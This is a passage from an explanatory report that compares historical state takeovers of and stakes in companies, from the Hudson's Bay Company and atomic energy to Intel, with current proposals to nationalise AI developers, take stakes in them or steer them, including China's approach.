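The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its territory without a bankruptcy or a rebellion. Its 1670 charter had granted it Rupert's Land, the vast area of North America whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay. Canada became a self-governing country in 1867, the same year the United States bought Alaska, and wanted to settle the west before Americans did.

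The Company signed the deed of surrender in November 1869, and the transfer took effect on 15 July 1870. Canada paid £300,000, and the Company kept the land around its trading posts, the right to claim a twentieth of the fertile prairie (about seven million acres) and its freedom to trade. The land turned out to be worth far more than the cash, and the Company stayed in business until 2025.

Nobody had consulted the people of Rupert's Land about its transfer to Canada. At the Red River settlement, the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, formed their own government under Louis Riel and kept the incoming Canadian governor out. Canada postponed the transfer and negotiated, and the settlement joined Canada as the province of Manitoba. Most of Rupert's Land belonged to Indigenous nations who had never accepted that the Hudson's Bay Company owned it.

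This sale worked because the Company's governing powers could be separated from its business, so it could give up a territory and go on selling furs. An AI developer would find it much harder to sell the government its hacking capability and keep the rest of its business, because the same model that finds flaws in software also writes software for paying customers.

### Atomic energy: public ownership before there was an industry

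President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Act made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the only lawful owner of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It also required the Commission to own nearly all the plants that produced this material. Information about atomic weapons was secret as soon as anyone produced it, even if that person was a scientist with no connection to the government.

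The government had to compensate hardly anyone because it already owned the plants, having spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb. Private organisations continued to run many of them under contract. General Electric operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The state decided what to make and who could have it, but most of the scientists and engineers never became civil servants.

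In 1954 Congress let companies own and run reactors under licence, because it wanted private investment in nuclear power and worried about falling behind other countries. The government still owned the fuel until 1964.

Public ownership kept bomb material out of private hands in the United States, but it didn't stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the wartime project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also cut off most cooperation with Britain, which built its own bomb by 1952.

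The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is weakest on funding and copying. The state already owned the nuclear facilities in 1946, but it would have to buy the assets of AI developers, which raised most of their own capital. Officials could also count and guard fissile material. They can do the same with advanced chips, but it is much harder with a model's weights because these can be copied.

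### The steel mills and the limits of presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most US steel mills hours before steelworkers were due to strike. The companies' presidents would keep running the mills on the government's behalf. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief rather than on a specific law.

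On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, in *Youngstown v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has been the most influential. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to prevent strikes. Truman returned the mills, and the workers struck for 53 days.

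Truman had a limited power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act but had not used the Act's procedure. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an essay by the journalist Spencer Ackerman in Forever Wars, notes that Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

The ruling limits what a president can do alone, but Congress can still authorise a seizure. President Wilson used a 1916 law to take control of the railways in December 1917, when wartime traffic had jammed them. The government guaranteed the owners their average income from earlier years and returned the railways in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion.

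Unlike a railway, an AI company might not still be useful after two years of government management, because its models lose most of their commercial value within months and it has to keep training new ones. Temporary control would therefore be better suited to an emergency lasting weeks than to a long war. One example is an attack that only one company's model could help to stop.

### Who should own AI developers

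Ackerman wants the public to own the AI companies outright. In Forever Wars in November 2025, he argued that if AI is vital to national security, as the companies claim, a few billionaires should not control it. He expected an investment bubble to burst and the companies to ask for a rescue, which would let the government dictate terms. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wrote that the owners "should get nothing" and called public ownership a matter of sovereignty.

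The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without "just compensation". Ackerman accepts that the Defense Production Act may not authorise outright nationalisation. He suggests restoring the lapsed requisition power and hopes that the Supreme Court might abandon *Youngstown*. But even the old requisition power required payment. His plan is legally strongest in the situation he predicts, in which a company is insolvent and its shares are worth little or nothing.

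Nationalising these companies while they are thriving would require very large compensation. OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, more than four times the $200 billion the federal government spends on research and development each year. SpaceX listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.8 trillion, though that also covered its rockets and Starlink.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the US should wait for the companies' price to fall before nationalising them. They doubt that frontier AI can make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train and soon out of date, and competitors give similar ones away. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders want national laboratories to continue the research and the data centres to operate like public water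 or electricity utilities.

Buying after a collapse has a precedent. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US Treasury took about 61 per cent of the company. It sold its last shares in 2013, losing about $11 billion overall. But the collapse that Schneier and Sanders's plan depends on has not happened, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November. The plan also gives the government no control over a developer that stays profitable, which is when the developer has the most power.

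Nationalisation could also make it harder to keep staff. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave. Many of the best researchers probably would leave, since other companies pay them far more than any federal salary. The state might avoid this by owning the assets and paying a university or company to employ the staff, as with the contractors at Los Alamos and Hanford, but it would then have to accept salaries that voters might resent.

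*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, forecasts US government policy rather than recommending it. It predicts that officials will acquire control gradually, through measures such as inspections, shareholdings, restrictions on customers and security rules for staff, and will take over a company only as a last resort. It argues that ownership is different from control, and that the government mainly wants control over uses that affect national security.

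Events since then have mostly followed that prediction. The government has used export law, a blacklist, voluntary testing and the threat of compulsory orders without buying a single AI developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a similar progression, from reporting requirements to conditions on training and release, and then to classified work under government direction. It names four events that could push Washington further:

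1. A model passes a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology.
2. Officials learn too late about a major training run or release.
3. The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
4. China makes a breakthrough, or gives its military such a model.

The first and third have partly happened. *The Cairo Review* also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI more capable than people, and treats it as contingency planning. A frightened Congress might give much less weight to legal and financial obstacles that look decisive now.

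A weakness of gradual control is that the public may not know about it or get to debate it. Congress would have to approve and fund an open takeover, so the public would know about it and could argue over it. A president can use many of the smaller measures alone, as with the unpublished order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Adam Thierer rejects both state ownership and gradual state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody knows which ideas will work until competing firms have tried them, and that officials would choose winners for political reasons. He would deal with AI's risks through broad taxes and general regulation. The history of American nuclear power partly supports him, since private investment came only after the state gave up part of its monopoly. The rapid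 growth of China's state-owned launch company is evidence against his view. Thierer also condemns small public stakes, although a government that holds only non-voting shares does not choose a company's technology.

A better argument against full ownership is that it concentrates power in the executive. When the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without limits on domestic surveillance, Anthropic, as a private company, could refuse and take its complaint to court. The managers of a state-owned Anthropic would have had to obey or resign. Congress tried to limit this danger in 1946 by giving control of atomic energy to a civilian commission overseen by a powerful congressional committee. A similar commission could own AI models, but its members would still need the courage to refuse the president who appointed them.

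Foreign competition makes any takeover riskier. Chinese developers are some months behind American ones, and a company could lose that much time while being reorganised. A takeover would also do nothing about the Chinese models that anyone can download.

### Owning a model instead of a company

A government can acquire some of the capability without owning any part of the firms. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government that holds a model's weights "commands the capability on its own terms", because no supplier can withdraw them. This is true of the copy the government holds, but that copy falls behind newer models, and the best downloadable models are Chinese.

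The Swiss government has funded its own model, Apertus, which public researchers trained on a public supercomputer. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, see it as a start towards a "public option" that private companies would have to match, but admit that it can't seriously compete with OpenAI's or Anthropic's latest models. A public model could reduce dependence on private companies by handling routine government work, but an agency facing hackers with newer models would still need a private supplier.

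### Crown shares and modern stakes

Governments have held stakes in trading companies since the seventeenth century. When Louis XIV's government founded the French East India Company in 1664, it sought 15 million livres, of which the king promised three million. Officials pressed courtiers and towns to subscribe, but many merchants distrusted a company that the king could direct, and subscribers never paid the full amount. In Portugal, the crown supplied most of the capital for an India company in 1628 because merchants would not invest, and it closed the company five years later. Royal investment gave both crowns influence over their companies but discouraged the private investors they needed.

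The US government's stake in Intel, the American chipmaker, came with much less control. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 per cent of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded to Intel. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, the outcome officials most wanted to prevent.

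In exchange for its shares, the government gave up its contractual rights to share Intel's profits and reclaim earlier grants. Being a passive shareholder gives it few ways to make the company meet its demands.

The rights attached to a single special share can give a government more control than a larger ordinary holding, at no cost. In June 2025 the US government let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel in return for one such share. The share carries no right to profits, but the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, shift production abroad or, in some cases, close plants. That September US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but reversed the decision after the administration reportedly threatened to use its veto.

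A similar share in an AI developer could let officials veto the sale of its weights or a move abroad. If the veto also covered new models, it would work like a licence without published standards or a right of appeal.

### The proposals for AI stakes

In July 2026 OpenAI was reportedly in early talks to give the US government 5 per cent of the company. Under the plan described in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), other leading American developers would do the same, and a public fund would hold the shares. The plan was based on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. It would probably need an act of Congress.

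The 5 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion in March, or about $125 for each American. A dividend of 5 per cent a year would pay each person about $6, so the money alone does not explain the offer. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) links it to rising political pressure, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) mentions official concern about the misuse of advanced models. Days earlier, according to NBC Palm Springs, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model to approved partners.

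President Trump described public stakes as "almost a partnership with the American public". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) calls them a payment companies make so the president will leave them alone. Both descriptions could fit, since a company may sincerely want to share its profits and also hope for gentler treatment.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that AI companies would pay by handing over half their stock. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, so it could block decisions but not dictate them. The bill he introduced on 18 June would apply the tax to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million (Munis, 2026, *Make AI work for ordinary people*). The president would nominate a seven-member commission to represent the public,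 and the Senate would confirm it.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5 per cent dividend. That dividend would total $350 billion, which is enough to cover the payments. But private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet profitable when he introduced the bill. Courts would also have to decide whether a tax paid in shares is a tax or a taking that requires compensation. Munis thinks the bill is unlikely to become law, and reports that Altman told Sanders he could not support a 50 per cent stake.

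Public ownership could also weaken regulation. Sanders and Schneier argue that a government whose fund grows with AI companies' share prices will want those companies to sell more and face fewer rules. They point to Norway, where they think oil wealth has slowed government action on climate change. Earlier, many British MPs held East India Company stock while Parliament was deciding how to control the company. A national fund would give every voter a similar financial interest in AI companies.

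Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts this danger but thinks careful rules could contain it. A separate fund would hold a small stake with few or no votes, and the ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no part in running it. Companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law, and no promise of rescue. These rules would protect regulators from temptation but remove nearly all the control that Senator Sanders wants. It is hard to see how a public stake could be both a safe investment and a means of control.

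Board seats have a more modest use, which is to give the government early information. A director owes a duty to the company and all its shareholders, so a government nominee could not simply follow a minister's orders. But the nominee would hear about unreleased models and safety problems long before the public did. The nominee would need permission to pass confidential information to regulators, and without it the seat would be of little use. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but he had retired from government and does not represent it.

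### How China controls its AI firms

China could nationalise its AI developers more easily than the United States could, but its government has less need to. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials register models before public release, review companies' cybersecurity and data, allocate computing power, and arrange partnerships with state-owned firms. They also give informal instructions that companies rarely refuse.

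Even a small shareholding can add to a state's influence over a firm. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A 1 per cent shareholder could not normally expect a board seat. This stake mattered because the investor had the state's backing and ByteDance could not have challenged the state in an independent court.

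*The Cairo Review* argues that a full takeover would damage what makes the Chinese developers useful. They depend on young engineers, competition and contact with researchers abroad, and a company that answered mainly to officials could fall behind even with plenty of state computing power. This is a plausible explanation for Beijing's restraint, though outsiders can't observe how much its informal instructions already slow the companies down. American chip controls also hold them back, so their lag behind American developers doesn't show how much of the delay comes from those instructions.

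American officials could copy some of these tools, such as registration and special shares, but not the lack of independent courts that makes them so effective in China. Without independent courts, American companies would lose the protection that Anthropic used against the Pentagon.

### What ownership changed

| Case | Change in conduct or capability | Timing | Did it last? | Cost to the state |
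|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 1796–1799 | Company rule ended, but old officials blocked reform | After bankruptcy | Yes | Large debts |
| East India Company, 1858 | The Crown gained the army and the government of India | After the rebellion | Yes | About 10,000 trained soldiers |
| Hudson's Bay Company, 1870 | Canada gained the territory, and the trade continued | Before any collapse | Yes | £300,000, much farmland and a local revolt |
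| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Private firms could not own fissile material | After Hiroshima, but before a private industry | Until 1954 for reactors and 1964 for fuel | British cooperation and private investment |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | It delayed a strike by about eight weeks | Before a wartime shortage | No | Little |
| Intel stake, 2025 | None clearly due to the shares | Before any failure | Too early to tell | Conditions on earlier grants |

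Taking over a company changed who held its power more reliably than it changed how that power was used. The Crown stopped annexing Indian princely states when a ruler died without an heir, a Company practice that had caused much resentment, but it fought new wars in Afghanistan and Burma. A famine between 1876 and 1878 killed millions of people under its rule. A president who feared losing to China could likewise take over an AI developer and train the same models just as fast.

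The company takeovers lasted because legislatures or governments with undisputed authority had approved them, and because no owner still had both a grievance and the means to reverse them. Truman's seizure lacked that authority. Congress itself loosened the atomic monopoly, which is a better way for a control to end than being struck down in court.

The price of taking control has depended heavily on timing. Congress paid almost nothing for control of fissile material because no private industry yet existed, and the Dutch state acquired the VOC by taking on its debts. With frontier AI, it is too late to act before an industry exists, and the collapse that Ackerman and Schneier expect has not happened. A government that took over a developer today would pay close to full price for a company whose engineers could resign immediately, leaving behind model weights that would be out of date within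 a year.
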